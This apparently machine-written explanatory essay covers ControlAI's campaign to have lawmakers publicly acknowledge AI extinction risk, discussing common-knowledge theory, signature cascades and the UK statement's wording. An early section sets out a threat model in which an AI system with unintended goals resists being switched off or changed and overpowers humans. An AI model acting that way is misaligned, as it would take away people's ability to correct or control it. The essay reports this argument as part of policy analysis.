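# Getting lawmakers to acknowledge AI extinction risk in public as a route to a ban on superintelligence

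## The strategy and where it came from

ControlAI is a non-profit that wants an international ban on superintelligent AI. Its staff meet lawmakers one at a time, explain why such AI might kill everyone, and ask them to say publicly that the danger is real. They started with the UK Parliament in late 2024 and have since expanded to Canada, the United States and Germany. The strategy is based on the claims that governments will not ban such a valuable technology until many lawmakers have publicly acknowledged that it could cause human extinction, and that many lawmakers will acknowledge this once somebody tells them about it.

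By September 2026 there were bills to ban superintelligence in both the US and the UK, as Perrigo reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). More than 70 British lawmakers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the UK bill. According to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026), the government replied that a ban was not the right approach.

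### Superintelligence and the case for fearing it

Superintelligence, which campaigners often abbreviate as "ASI" (artificial superintelligence), means AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all tasks. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, calls it hypothetical and notes a continuing debate over whether it is possible and, if so, whether anyone could control it. ControlAI's definition is stricter and covers only systems more intelligent than all of humanity combined. The difference hardly matters in a conversation with a lawmaker, but it would matter a good deal in a law, because a regulator has to know which systems the law covers.

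The argument that superintelligence could cause extinction has only a few steps. Engineers train modern AI systems instead of programming them line by line, so they do not fully know what goals a system has picked up. A system with goals different from ours would have a reason to resist being switched off or changed, because either would stop it from reaching those goals. If it were also far more capable than people at nearly everything, it would probably win. The argument requires only that human survival is not among the system's goals, not that the system hates people.

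Nobody knows how likely this is, and expert estimates vary widely. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Their median answer was 5%, and a minority with very high answers pulled the mean up to 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects estimates from prominent individuals. Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award in computer science, put the chance of catastrophe at 20% in 2023, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put it at 10 to 25%. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, gave a figure above 10% for the next decade alone, as Common Dreams reported in September 2026. These people were not all estimating the same event,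 since a catastrophe can fall short of extinction, but each estimate is too high to ignore if it is roughly right.

Others think the worry is mistaken. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, argues that a superintelligent machine would have no intrinsic desire to preserve itself. The usual reply is that it would not need one, since almost any goal would give it a reason to stay switched on. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, told a US Senate briefing that she did not think AI was an existential risk, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI’s existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024).

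*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which the AI experts least familiar with safety research were the least concerned. This may be because reading about the risk persuades people, or because people who already worry about it are more likely to read about it.

### The Direct Institutional Plan

ControlAI does not ask lawmakers to settle this dispute. It asks them to notice that serious people inside the field fear extinction, and to act on that. The strategy has a name, and ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* reduces it to two steps:

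1. Design policies that target superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it.
2. Inform every relevant person in the democratic process, and convince each of them to take a stance on those policies.

The policies on ControlAI's list would ban the deliberate development of superintelligence, prohibit dangerous capabilities such as hacking and automated AI research, require companies to show before running a system that it will not use forbidden capabilities, and require licences for advanced AI development. Countries would adopt these measures at home first, then build support for a treaty. The "relevant people" include ministers, civil servants, journalists and civil society groups as well as lawmakers. ControlAI invites any citizen or organisation to carry out the plan independently.

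Campaigners talk about extinction from the start. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder and chief executive, wrote the group's 2026 funding plan, *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, with Amadori and Alfour. They reject what they see as a common belief in their field, that ordinary people cannot follow the argument and need some cleverer form of persuasion. They write that in more than 300 meetings with lawmakers, most had never heard anyone explain extinction risk, and that a single honest conversation was often enough to win support. This is the campaign's own account, and it describes lawmakers who had agreed to a meeting, so it may somewhat overstate how well the method works.

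In Britain the most visible part of the plan is the briefing, a meeting in which campaigners explain the risk to a lawmaker or staff and ask for support. lgonza's post *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* gives the full sequence as outreach, briefing, signature, public statement and parliamentary action. The post comes from members of Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI, and they declare the conflict of interest. Lawmakers who agree sign a short statement that cites the risk of extinction and asks for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems.

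Binding regulation means legal duties on AI developers, which may fall well short of a ban, so a lawmaker who signs has endorsed much less than the Direct Institutional Plan contains. The strategy needs some signers to go further later. The Labour Party promised binding regulation in its 2024 manifesto and won that year's election, but according to Rough, the government has not introduced legislation for it.

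### From lawmakers to a treaty

A British law would not stop a company in California, and for that reason the strategy has to end in an international agreement. Miotti and colleagues start from that agreement and work backwards to what their staff do each week. In forward order, the chain looks like this:

1. Lawmakers, journalists and the public learn that superintelligence could cause human extinction.
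2. They put pressure on the executive, the part of government that negotiates on national and global security.
3. Several governments come to treat a ban as a top priority and form a coalition.
4. The coalition secures a treaty that bans superintelligence, and uses rewards and penalties to bring in countries that hold out.

Campaigners begin with lawmakers, even though the executive does the negotiating, on the view that governments rarely take bold positions on their own. Ministers and officials respond to colleagues, family, the news, opinion polls and the next election. Lawmakers are one of the more formal sources of pressure, since the US Congress controls public spending and a parliament can remove a government through a vote of no confidence.

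The authors argue that this pressure has to come from all over society and has to be about extinction in particular. A country that adopted a ban would give up economic and military advantages, and a government can easily ignore a demand for such a sacrifice when it comes from one small faction. People who only vaguely dislike AI will accept half-measures, they say, and only a belief that human survival is at stake will keep a government committed to a ban despite the losses. ControlAI, which previously campaigned against deepfakes, has therefore campaigned only on extinction risk since the end of 2024.

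Miotti (2026), in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*, wants a critical mass of countries to take superintelligence at least as seriously as nuclear war. This coalition could then use the tools governments have used against the spread of nuclear weapons, such as inspections and sanctions. ControlAI gives priority to the G7 countries, which it regards as the most powerful ones that democratic persuasion can reach. The G7 does not include China, and if China or any other country refused to join, the coalition would have to be strong enough to deter it from building superintelligence.

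Miotti and colleagues put the strategy's chance of success at about 10% with a budget of $50 million a year and about 30% with roughly $500 million. They say these figures come mostly from gut feeling, so they are unreliable. The hurdles they list are more informative. Among other things, superintelligence would have to become one of the ten most salient issues in the United States and in two or three other major countries, and the public debate would have to stay on extinction without becoming confused.

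Hardly any of this happens in Westminster. When ControlAI published the plan, it had counted 120 lawmakers who supported its campaign and 21 public declarations about extinction risk or preventing superintelligence by UK lawmakers whom its staff had briefed. Those numbers measure progress at the beginning of the chain, where a campaign could do very well and still never get a treaty.

### The one-sentence statement of May 2023

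The idea of collecting signatures under a short sentence about extinction is older than the campaign. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its *Statement on AI Risk*. In its single sentence, the signatories called on the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority, alongside other large dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war.

The statement made news because of who signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of three leading AI companies (Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei), Hinton and Bengio, the researchers who wrote the standard textbook on AI, professors from Chinese universities, and scholars of pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. A former president of Estonia also signed. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*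 noted that no leader from Meta signed, and neither did LeCun, who worked there. The sentence they signed contains no policy, which probably helps explain why people who were building advanced AI could sign it alongside people who wanted them to stop.

The Center for AI Safety gave two reasons for keeping its statement so short. Experts found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a short statement might make this easier. The Center also wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts shared the concern. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Miotti describes ControlAI's approach in the same terms, and García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that the briefings she held for ControlAI aimed to create common knowledge of AI risks.

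When ControlAI set out to get lawmakers to acknowledge AI extinction risk, very few had signed a statement on it, though there seem to have been at least three. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California with a degree in computer science, signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* in 2023. The longer list of signers also includes Lord Fairfax and Lord Strathcarron, both of the House of Lords. lgonza writes that Lieu was the only sitting legislator in the world who had signed such a statement when the campaign launched, which could be right if the two lords added their names later.

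Some of the same people were involved in both efforts. Miotti signed the 2023 statement as head of strategy at the AI company Conjecture. Conjecture's chief executive, Connor Leahy, who now leads ControlAI's work in the United States, also signed it. Miotti and colleagues say the statement established common knowledge and has helped them greatly, but they think it was not enough. Most of the lawmakers they met had never heard of it, and those who learned of it were not much impressed that an expert had signed one sentence once. They write that this looks "weak and almost fake" to a politician when the expert believes the human race could end.

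ControlAI therefore changed two things. It asks lawmakers to sign, whereas the Center mostly gathered experts' signatures, and it keeps asking, month after month, so that each new name makes the next one easier to get. But a lawmaker who signs one statement once is open to the same complaint that ControlAI makes about the experts. ControlAI seems to have recognized this, since it later began to count public declarations as well as signatures.

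### Parliamentary terms

Most of the evidence on the strategy comes from the UK, where MPs are the elected members of the House of Commons. Peers, in this context, are members of the House of Lords, the unelected second chamber, which can revise and delay bills but seldom stops the Commons from passing them. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland also have devolved legislatures (the Scottish Parliament, the Senedd and the Northern Ireland Assembly), which make law on the subjects that the UK Parliament has handed over to them.

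ControlAI's totals combine all of these. Of its 125 signers on 5 May 2026, lgonza counts 93 at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. Roughly 46 signers are therefore MPs, about 7% of the 650 in the Commons, the chamber that matters most for a ban.

A backbencher is an MP or peer who holds no government post and does not act as a spokesperson for an opposition party. Backbenchers are freer than ministers to say what they think, and have much less power to do anything about it. Three of the tools open to them come up often in this campaign:

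- An amendment is a proposed change to the text of a bill that is already before Parliament. If it passes, it becomes part of the bill.
- An Early Day Motion is a motion for which the Commons has set no date for debate, and almost none ever gets one. Other MPs add their names to it, so in practice it works like a petition among MPs.
- A Ten Minute Rule bill gives a backbench MP about ten minutes in the Commons to argue for a new law, after which an opponent may speak for as long. Few become law, because the government controls most of the time for debate, but they put a proposal on the record and attract some attention.

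### Four objections

Some critics hold that lawmakers risk nothing by signing a statement, so a signature reveals little about what they will do later. Others doubt that the signers, after perhaps a single meeting, understand the technology well enough for their support to mean much. A campaign that speaks only of extinction may also be too narrow. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* raises this concern, arguing that other harms from AI move more people to act. Public pledges may also provoke a partisan backlash, so that a concern which now has supporters in several parties becomes identified with one side.

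## Why acknowledgment has to be public

Miotti and colleagues wanted their briefings to produce something that accumulates over time, so they publish supporters' names in the hope that each will bring in others. If a campaign persuaded lawmakers in private and asked for nothing in writing, they would know about the risk and could vote accordingly when a bill came up, but nobody outside the meeting would learn that they had changed their minds.

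Getting lawmakers to acknowledge the risk in public can only work as a route to a ban if they hold back partly because of what they think their colleagues think. Game theory explains why sensible people would do that. Political scientists have used surveys and experiments to test whether legislators do, but almost all of their evidence comes from issues other than AI.

### Mutual and common knowledge

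Suppose two MPs, Anna and Ben, have each read that leading scientists fear human extinction from AI. Each read it alone, so neither knows whether the other has heard about it. This is called mutual knowledge, which means that everyone knows something but may not know that the others know it.

Now suppose a campaigner privately tells Anna that Ben has read the warning, and privately tells Ben that Anna has. Anna now knows that Ben knows, but for all she knows, Ben thinks she has never heard of it. Another round of private messages would fix this but leave the same kind of gap one level up. If instead a scientist gives the warning aloud in a room where Anna and Ben can see each other listening, it becomes common knowledge, which means that Anna knows that Ben knows, she knows that he knows that she knows, and so on without end.

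Let K(E) mean that everyone in the group knows the fact E. E is mutual knowledge if K(E) is true, and common knowledge if K(E), K(K(E)), K(K(K(E))) and so on are all true.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* traces the idea to David Hume, who argued in 1740 that people can keep up a useful convention only if they all know what to expect from one another. The philosopher David Lewis built a full theory of conventions on it in 1969. Drivers keep to one side of the road because each expects the others to, and expects them to expect the same. Robert Aumann gave the formal definition in 1976 and used it to prove that two rational people who start from the same assumptions must agree on how likely something is once their estimates are common knowledge.

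The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows* (2025) that a conspicuous public event lets people know at once that everyone knows something, that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. They don't have to think through each level, which no mind could do because the series is infinite. His opening example is the boy who says that the emperor is naked. Everyone in the crowd could already see it, but once the boy had said it where they could all hear, they also knew that everyone else had seen it, and their deference turned to ridicule.

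The political scientist Michael Chwe looked for the same effect in advertising. Someone who watches the Super Bowl, the American football final, knows that tens of millions of others are watching the same advertisements. Pinker recounts Chwe's finding, from the 2001 book *Rational Ritual*, that companies selling things people use in public, such as beer, cars and shoes, advertise there more heavily than companies selling batteries or motor oil, and will pay more per viewer, which the size of the audience alone would not explain.

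*Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) distinguishes an event that many people see from one that people see each other seeing. In one example, the residents of an apartment building each watch an act of vandalism in the courtyard through a crack in the drapes, and none of them knows that the others saw it too. An MP who sits alone in her office and looks up the list of signers on a campaign website is in a similar position, since she cannot tell which colleagues have looked. A debate in the chamber or a letter in a national newspaper comes closer to common knowledge, because she can assume that her colleagues noticed it too.

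The same researchers asked participants to read stories in which two characters learned of an event either together or separately, and to rate how sure they were of what each character believed about the other's beliefs. When the characters witnessed the event together, average confidence stayed above 72% even for beliefs nested six deep. But participants also saw common knowledge where there was none. In 23% of cases, they thought endlessly nested beliefs were reasonable for a character who knew about the other, even though the other knew nothing about her. Campaigners who look at their own list every day could easily make the same mistake and assume all of Parliament has seen it.

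### Speaking up as a coordination problem

Common knowledge matters when a person's best choice depends on what others choose. Suppose a lawmaker already believes that AI could cause extinction and is deciding whether to say so publicly. If enough colleagues also speak, she gains 2 points on a scale that weighs both her conscience and her career. If she speaks alone, she looks like a crank and loses 3. If she stays silent, she gets 0 whatever her colleagues do.

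Let p be the chance that enough others speak. On average, speaking is worth 2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3, which is above zero only when p is greater than 0.6. A lawmaker who thinks there is a 50% chance that enough others will speak will therefore say nothing, even though she is sure that the danger is real.

More generally, with a gain of G and a loss of L, she speaks when p is greater than L/(G + L). A published list can raise p. Respected signers can also lower L, since she will look less odd beside them even if they are few. A briefing can raise G by convincing her that more is at stake. If L is 3 and G rises from 2 to 7, the chance of company she needs falls from 60% to 30%. So private conviction can be enough, but only in lawmakers who hold it very strongly or do not mind standing alone.

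Her colleagues face the same choice. How likely they are to speak depends on what they expect her to do, which depends on what they think she expects of them. De Freitas and colleagues give the textbook example, in which two army divisions will defeat an enemy if both attack but lose badly if only one does. However many messages the generals exchange, neither can be completely certain that the other will attack. Among the lawmakers, it is stable for everyone to stay silent and also stable for everyone to speak, so they could all stay silent even if each would prefer to speak along with the others.

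Kyle Thomas, Peter DeScioli, Omar Haque and Pinker tested how people behave in such a situation in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*. Pairs of participants played a butcher and a baker in an online game, and were paid according to the result. Each could work alone for a small but certain profit, or try to earn more by combining hot dogs with buns. Some players knew that working together would pay better, but not what their partner knew. Others also knew that their partner knew, and some of these knew that the partner knew that they knew. In the last condition, a loudspeaker announced the opportunity to both players, which made it common knowledge. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015), about 15% of players tried to work together when their knowledge was private, about 50% when it was shared, and 85% when it was common.

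The effect is large, but the setting was much simpler than a parliament. Working together was clearly better for both players, and neither had to worry about a party leader or a local newspaper. The rise from 15% to 50% also happened without a public announcement, so a campaigner who privately tells a lawmaker which of her colleagues are worried may get a good part of the benefit before publishing anything.

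### Thresholds and cascades

In practice, a lawmaker probably looks at the list of signatories and signs if it is long enough, rather than calculating p. The sociologist Mark Granovetter built a model on this idea in 1978. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will.

Suppose ten lawmakers have thresholds of 0 through 9, one each, where a threshold is the number of others who must sign before that lawmaker will. The lawmaker with a threshold of 0 signs first. That one name is enough for the lawmaker with a threshold of 1, two names are enough for the next, and so on until all ten have signed.

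If the second lawmaker's threshold rises from 1 to 2 and everyone else's stays the same, the first lawmaker still signs, but nobody else does, because each of the others needs to see at least two names first. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6. Someone who interviewed all ten lawmakers in each group would think the groups nearly identical, yet all ten sign in the original group and only one signs in the changed group.

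A campaign can close this gap if an unusually good briefing persuades any one of the nine holdouts to sign regardless of how many others have. The list then grows to two names, the remaining lawmakers with a threshold of 2 sign, and everyone else follows. One-to-one persuasion is most valuable at gaps like this and achieves much less where the next lawmaker was about to sign anyway.

The order of asking also matters, at least if campaigners ask each person only once. With the original thresholds, starting with the lowest and working up gets ten signatures, while starting with the highest and working down gets only one, because everyone from 9 down to 1 sees an empty list and declines. Asking them again later helps if they don't feel bound by their first answer. It is still better to begin with people who are likely to sign alone, such as members who already speak up about technology, and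 to approach the cautious ones once there are signatures to show them.

Whether signatures will snowball therefore depends on how lawmakers' thresholds are distributed, and a growing list does not prove that they will. A hundred signatures could come from a hundred lawmakers with a threshold of 0, each of whom would have signed even if no one else had. In that case, every signature took its own persuasive meeting, and the next hundred will take at least another hundred meetings. If lawmakers are following one another, a campaign's recruitment figures should show that each signature gets easier to obtain as the list grows.

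An MP's threshold may also depend on who has signed. A Conservative MP might want to see three other Conservatives on the list and ignore thirty Labour names. Signatures could then spread through one party without reaching the others.

### Whether lawmakers are hiding their concern

Timur Kuran's *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) explains why these thresholds are hard to see in advance. People misrepresent what they want because of perceived social pressure, which Kuran, an economist, calls preference falsification. When many people do this, each sees others who appear content and concludes that hardly anyone shares his doubts. Kuran used the idea to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised nearly everyone, including the dissidents. Many people had opposed their governments in private, so a few open protests were enough to bring out far more people. Pinker told Social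 Science Space that autocrats fear common knowledge of their failings because no regime has the firepower to intimidate every citizen.

If many lawmakers fear extinction from AI but hide it, a published list could have a similar effect on a smaller scale. If they have never thought about the subject, they have no concern to reveal, and the briefings have to create it.

ControlAI says most of the lawmakers it met had never heard the argument, which suggests they were silent because they didn't know about the risk rather than because they were hiding their concern. The people Miotti and colleagues describe as keeping quiet work in the AI industry. Many researchers at AI companies, they say, worry about extinction and arrange much of their lives around it, but do not talk about it publicly. They also cite Sam Altman, who had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat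 to humanity's continued existence. When a US senator asked whether he had jobs in mind, Altman did not correct him and talked about employment.

So preference falsification may describe AI companies better than parliaments. The theory of coordination still applies to lawmakers, because those who have only just learned about the risk must also decide whether to acknowledge it publicly. But a campaign that is mostly informing people should expect support to grow at about the pace of its meetings, and has less reason to hope for a sudden surge like that of 1989.

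On 16 April 2026, a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a roundtable on AI with company executives and academics, which gives a glimpse of what lawmakers will say when they have a chance to talk. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news article on Rep. Dave Min's website, describes the worries that members of both parties raised. James Walkinshaw, a Democrat, was alarmed that federal workers might be putting sensitive data into chatbots. William Timmons, a Republican, asked about fake pornographic images of real people, and John McGuire, also a Republican, worried that an AI system might refuse to let soldiers use lethal force. Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, brought up the war with Iran and the energy that AI consumes. Min feared "a revolution" if Congress did not prepare for the effects on his constituents.

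Of the eight members in the article, only Eli Crane, a Republican from Arizona, came close to mentioning extinction. He asked whether anyone on the panel believed that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, told the members that he did not think AI was going to kill people, though he wanted the government to fund safety research seriously.

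These members were plainly not afraid to sound worried about AI, and Crane's question shows that a Republican could raise the worst case explicitly. This is some evidence against the idea that a strong taboo keeps lawmakers silent. But Crane put it as a question to experts, and he may have wanted to see how others would react or may have just wanted to know the answer. A public event cannot show what lawmakers hide, so an anonymous survey would be a much better test if it asked them for both their own view of extinction risk and their guess about their colleagues' views.

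### What lawmakers believe about other people's views

Even lawmakers who say what they think can misjudge how many people agree with them. In *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites*, Broockman and Skovron (2017) used 3,765 surveys from 2012 and 2014 to ask American state legislators and candidates what share of the people in their district would agree with various policies. They then compared the guesses with a large opinion poll. On average, 84% of people in these districts supported background checks for all gun sales, but the politicians guessed 48%. For same-sex marriage, the true figure was 57% and the average guess was 50%. Politicians of both parties overestimated how conservative their districts were.

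Politicians in more liberal districts did guess that their constituents were more liberal, and the error was mostly a shift in one direction. Broockman and Skovron suspect that the shift came from whom politicians heard from, since Republican citizens were more likely to contact their representatives in those years. A campaign can take this as a reason to send letters, but it also means that a well-organised minority can make its view look more popular than it is.

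Climate change is a closer parallel to AI because it is also a danger that countries have to deal with together. *Politicians underestimate support for climate action even more than the general public* reports a survey of 1,599 serving German politicians. Across parties, they underestimated how willing the public was to accept climate taxes and laws. Mildenberger and Tingley (2017), in *Beliefs about Climate Beliefs*, ran six surveys in the United States and China, including one of just over 100 congressional staff. Respondents in both countries generally underestimated how many people accepted climate science or wanted action on it.

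They also found an egocentric bias, a tendency to assume that others think as we do. This complicates the theory behind the list. A lawmaker who fears superintelligence may already overestimate how many colleagues agree with her, so an accurate count would disappoint her. The lawmakers most likely to underestimate their colleagues' concern are those who aren't concerned themselves, and they have no wish to speak out anyway.

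Correcting people's mistaken beliefs about what others think can change their own views. When Mildenberger and Tingley told a random group of Americans that 98% of Chinese people believed in global warming, those Americans became more supportive of climate action. However, they were members of the public and only had to answer a survey.

Most of this research is about what politicians think voters believe. A list of lawmakers mainly informs lawmakers about each other, and there is less evidence on how they view their colleagues' opinions. The most relevant comes from Tanase, a Cambridge researcher who asked British MPs how many other parliamentarians would back a green product tax. According to an account of the study republished by TherapyToronto, MPs who expected little support from colleagues were less willing to champion the tax, whether or not they favoured it themselves. Tanase calls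 this some evidence of a "spiral of silence", in which people who think they are in the minority keep quiet and so make the minority look even smaller. But she found no such effect for insulation subsidies. EIC quotes her explanation of the wider problem, which is that even willing politicians felt their hands were tied.

The difference between the two policies may matter, because a new tax can hurt an MP who supports it alone, whereas hardly anyone gets into trouble for wanting better insulation. If fear of isolation only matters for risky positions, the case for a public list depends on whether talking about extinction is risky. It probably was in 2023. It should become less risky with every lawmaker who does it without suffering for it, so a campaign that succeeds in this way will also make its list less necessary.

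### Whether positions spread between lawmakers

Even if a list shows a lawmaker that her colleagues agree, it could have no effect on what she does. Adam Zelizer (2019), in *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow*, describes an experiment on whether one legislator's position influences another's. This is hard to study because legislators mostly talk to people who already agree with them. In the state legislature where Zelizer worked, most members shared a suite of offices with one or two colleagues. He arranged for randomly chosen legislators to receive research reports on particular bills, so chance determined which members had an officemate with a report on a given bill. Any difference in support for the bill between members with and without such an officemate would show the officemate's influence.

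For every ten legislators whom a report persuaded to support a bill, eight officemates came to support it too. Legislators received the reports between weeks five and eight of a session that lasted about fourteen weeks. Their support for the bills began to rise around weeks eight and nine, and their officemates' support followed around week ten or even twelve. Zelizer thinks the officemates watched what their colleagues did and copied it.

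He measured support partly by cosponsorship, which means adding one's name to a colleague's bill. Like signing a campaign statement, cosponsoring a bill is public and takes little effort. But the bills all concerned military veterans, a cause popular in both parties, and legislators may copy each other more readily when nobody is likely to object.

Zelizer, in *Is Position-Taking Contagious?*, reports two such experiments with more than 2,000 observations in total. In the second of them, some briefings came from staff and others from an advocate. Zelizer (2018), in *Supplementary Materials for “Is Position-Taking Contagious?”*, gives the effects on support in percentage points, first as simple comparisons and then with adjustments for differences between bills and between legislators:

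| Source of the briefing | Person affected | Simple estimate | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Legislator assigned the briefing | 16.7 | 4.4 |
| Staff | Officemate | 18.0 | 6.4 |
| Advocate | Legislator assigned the briefing | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Advocate | Officemate | 5.8 | 4.4 |

After adjustment, the gap between the effects of staff and the advocate is too small to mean much. The simple estimates look worse for ControlAI, whose briefers are advocates, because staff moved legislators by almost 17 points and the advocate moved them by almost nothing. The standard errors, which measure how far such estimates would vary by chance, range from 3.0 to 4.9 points. The only adjusted effect clearly above zero is the one on officemates of legislators assigned a staff briefing, which is about twice its standard error. Oddly, it is larger than the direct effect that is supposed to have caused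 it. The experiments make it likely that positions spread between close colleagues, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

Zelizer attributes the spread to legislators taking cues rather than coordinating. They do not have time to study most bills, so they follow someone they trust to have done so. The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* likewise describes lawmakers as following their best-informed colleagues. If support for a statement on AI spreads this way, who signs matters more than how many do, and the signature of one respected member of a science committee could sway as many colleagues as a dozen others.

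Officemates can take cues from each other in conversation, without a published list. A list can reach lawmakers who would never have discussed AI with a signer, although a name on a page is surely a weaker cue than a conversation with a friend.

### When a public list does not help

Many silent lawmakers probably do not want to speak, although the argument so far assumes that they do. An indifferent lawmaker gains nothing by speaking, so G is 0 in the formula above, and she would need a greater than 100% chance of company. More names will not persuade her to speak until somebody gives her a reason to care. They also will not persuade a lawmaker who understands the argument but opposes a ban because it would hurt employers in her constituency. An observer cannot tell from silence alone whether a lawmaker is indifferent, opposed or afraid of being isolated.

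A short list can make an MP less likely to speak. Suppose she guesses that 100 of her colleagues share her concern, then learns that a campaign has signed up only 20 after a year of asking. She will lower her guess, and with it her estimate of p. Publishing the list encourages only those MPs who expected fewer names.

The UK list had about 7% of the Commons on it in May 2026. That would impress someone who thought of extinction risk as science fiction. But it would disappoint anyone who had heard that Parliament was coming round to the idea, so campaigners who talk up their momentum raise the number of names they need to impress people.

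Readers also need to know how many lawmakers the campaign has approached. Twenty signatures from 40 meetings suggest that about half of the lawmakers who hear the argument will sign, whether or not they all believe it, while the same number from 600 meetings suggests that nearly all will refuse. A campaign that has met only a small part of a parliament should say so, because otherwise people will assume that everyone who hasn't signed has refused.

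A campaigner can also avoid publishing a very short list. In the example of ten lawmakers, the list got stuck at one name because the next two both had a threshold of 2. A campaigner could ask each of them to promise to sign if at least two others do. Those two and the lawmaker willing to sign alone make a group of three, so each has two others. The campaigner can then publish all three names on the same day, and the other seven will follow one by one.

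## Wording the statement and asking lawmakers to sign

According to lgonza, ControlAI had no parliamentary contacts when it started in the UK, so its staff wrote to lawmakers they didn't know. They asked them to sign a public statement that mentions extinction but calls for much less than ControlAI wants. In Canada in June 2026, they asked for an international ban on superintelligence from the start.

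### From cold email to published name

García Martínez began by looking for lawmakers who already took an interest in AI, which was slow and did not reach many people. Writing to lawmakers with no known interest worked better than she had expected. The procedure goes like this:

1. Staff email a lawmaker and offer a briefing. If nobody answers they write again, several times if necessary, because a reply often depends on whose message is at the top of the inbox at the right moment.
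2. One or (more often) two members of staff give the briefing, which takes about 45 minutes.
3. They ask the lawmaker to support the statement. They also ask which colleagues might be interested, and request an introduction to anyone who is hard to reach.
4. The lawmaker agrees. An email is enough.
5. ControlAI puts her name and photograph on its website.

García Martínez writes that nobody got angry about her repeated emails, and that some lawmakers thanked her for them. Few had anyone else to explain AI to them. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom deal mainly with constituents' problems, and some peers have no staff. She estimates that 80 to 85% of the lawmakers she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, which usually meant they had used ChatGPT for something simple.

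García Martínez starts the briefing by presenting the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and letting the lawmaker read the list of signatories. (Some are struck to find Bill Gates there.) If an adviser from a small non-profit simply announces that AI could wipe out humanity, the lawmaker will ask how, and the adviser has to prove it without any standing in the field. She then explains why the signatories are worried. Some lawmakers suspect that the chief executives on the list are hyping their own products, and she replies that Hinton left Google to speak about the risks and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to do the same.

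She also brings newspaper articles, which lawmakers often ask to keep, and a YouGov poll for ControlAI in which 87% of the British public wanted developers to prove their systems are safe before releasing them. She compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers have to prove them safe first. The arguments need to be easy to remember, because a lawmaker who signs will have to explain her decision to colleagues and constituents in her own words.

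### What a UK signer agrees to

The UK version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* has four sentences. In the first, signers report that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies want the world to give priority to "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI". This is true, so a lawmaker who thought these experts were badly wrong could endorse that sentence without lying. She doesn't give a probability of extinction or say she shares the experts' concern, though most readers will assume she shares it.

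On a strict reading, a UK signer has acknowledged only that experts fear extinction from AI. The campaign and its supporters vary in how they describe the statement. García Martínez writes that signers "acknowledged the concern" that AI poses an extinction risk, which is about right, while lgonza describes the text as recognising the risk itself.

The statement's second sentence says that specialised AI systems, such as those that advance science and medicine, "boost growth, innovation, and public services". This protects signers from the charge of being against technology, and it suits a Labour government that, as García Martínez noted in 2025, was talking mostly about growth and public services. But the intended contrast with superintelligence is easy to miss, because the statement defines neither kind of AI and some specialised systems already outperform every human at their one task.

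Signers then say that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". This is the boldest claim in the text, because signers assert it themselves and say "would" rather than "could". It is also vague, since one signer may be thinking of hackers, another of a hostile army and a third of human extinction. Miotti describes the signers as a coalition of lawmakers who recognise superintelligence as a national security threat, and the text supports that description.

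Finally, signers call on the UK to introduce binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems by "delivering on its promise". Labour MPs can sign this as a loyal request that their party keep its manifesto commitment, and Conservatives can sign it as a complaint that Labour hasn't. García Martínez says she and her colleagues asked every party for the same thing.

There is a gap between the last two sentences. If superintelligence would compromise global security, the obvious conclusion is that nobody should build it, and a signer who asks only for regulation has stopped short of that. In meetings, the staff's own proposals went further. García Martínez lists an independent regulator with the power to prohibit superintelligence and AI that improves itself, along with three kinds of licence:

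- A training licence for any model that takes more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic, to train.
- A compute licence for cloud providers whose hardware can perform more than 10¹⁷ such operations per second.
- An application licence for developers whose products make a licensed model more capable.

Hardware at the second limit would have to run nonstop for 10⁸ seconds, or about three years, to train a model at the first limit. The compute licence would therefore cover companies that are much too small to train a leading model on their own. The statement includes neither the limits nor the licence, so a lawmaker who dislikes licences can still sign it.

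The mild wording has attracted an unusually broad group of signatories, including former AI minister Viscount Camrose, two bishops, the left-wing Labour MP John McDonnell and the right-wing Conservative MP Sir Desmond Swayne. They would probably not all agree on a detailed bill.

The drawback is that a law merely requiring AI companies to report their safety tests would satisfy the request. Miotti and colleagues would consider such a law a small step at best, but many signers could reasonably say they had got what they asked for.

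### The dispute over the word "extinction"

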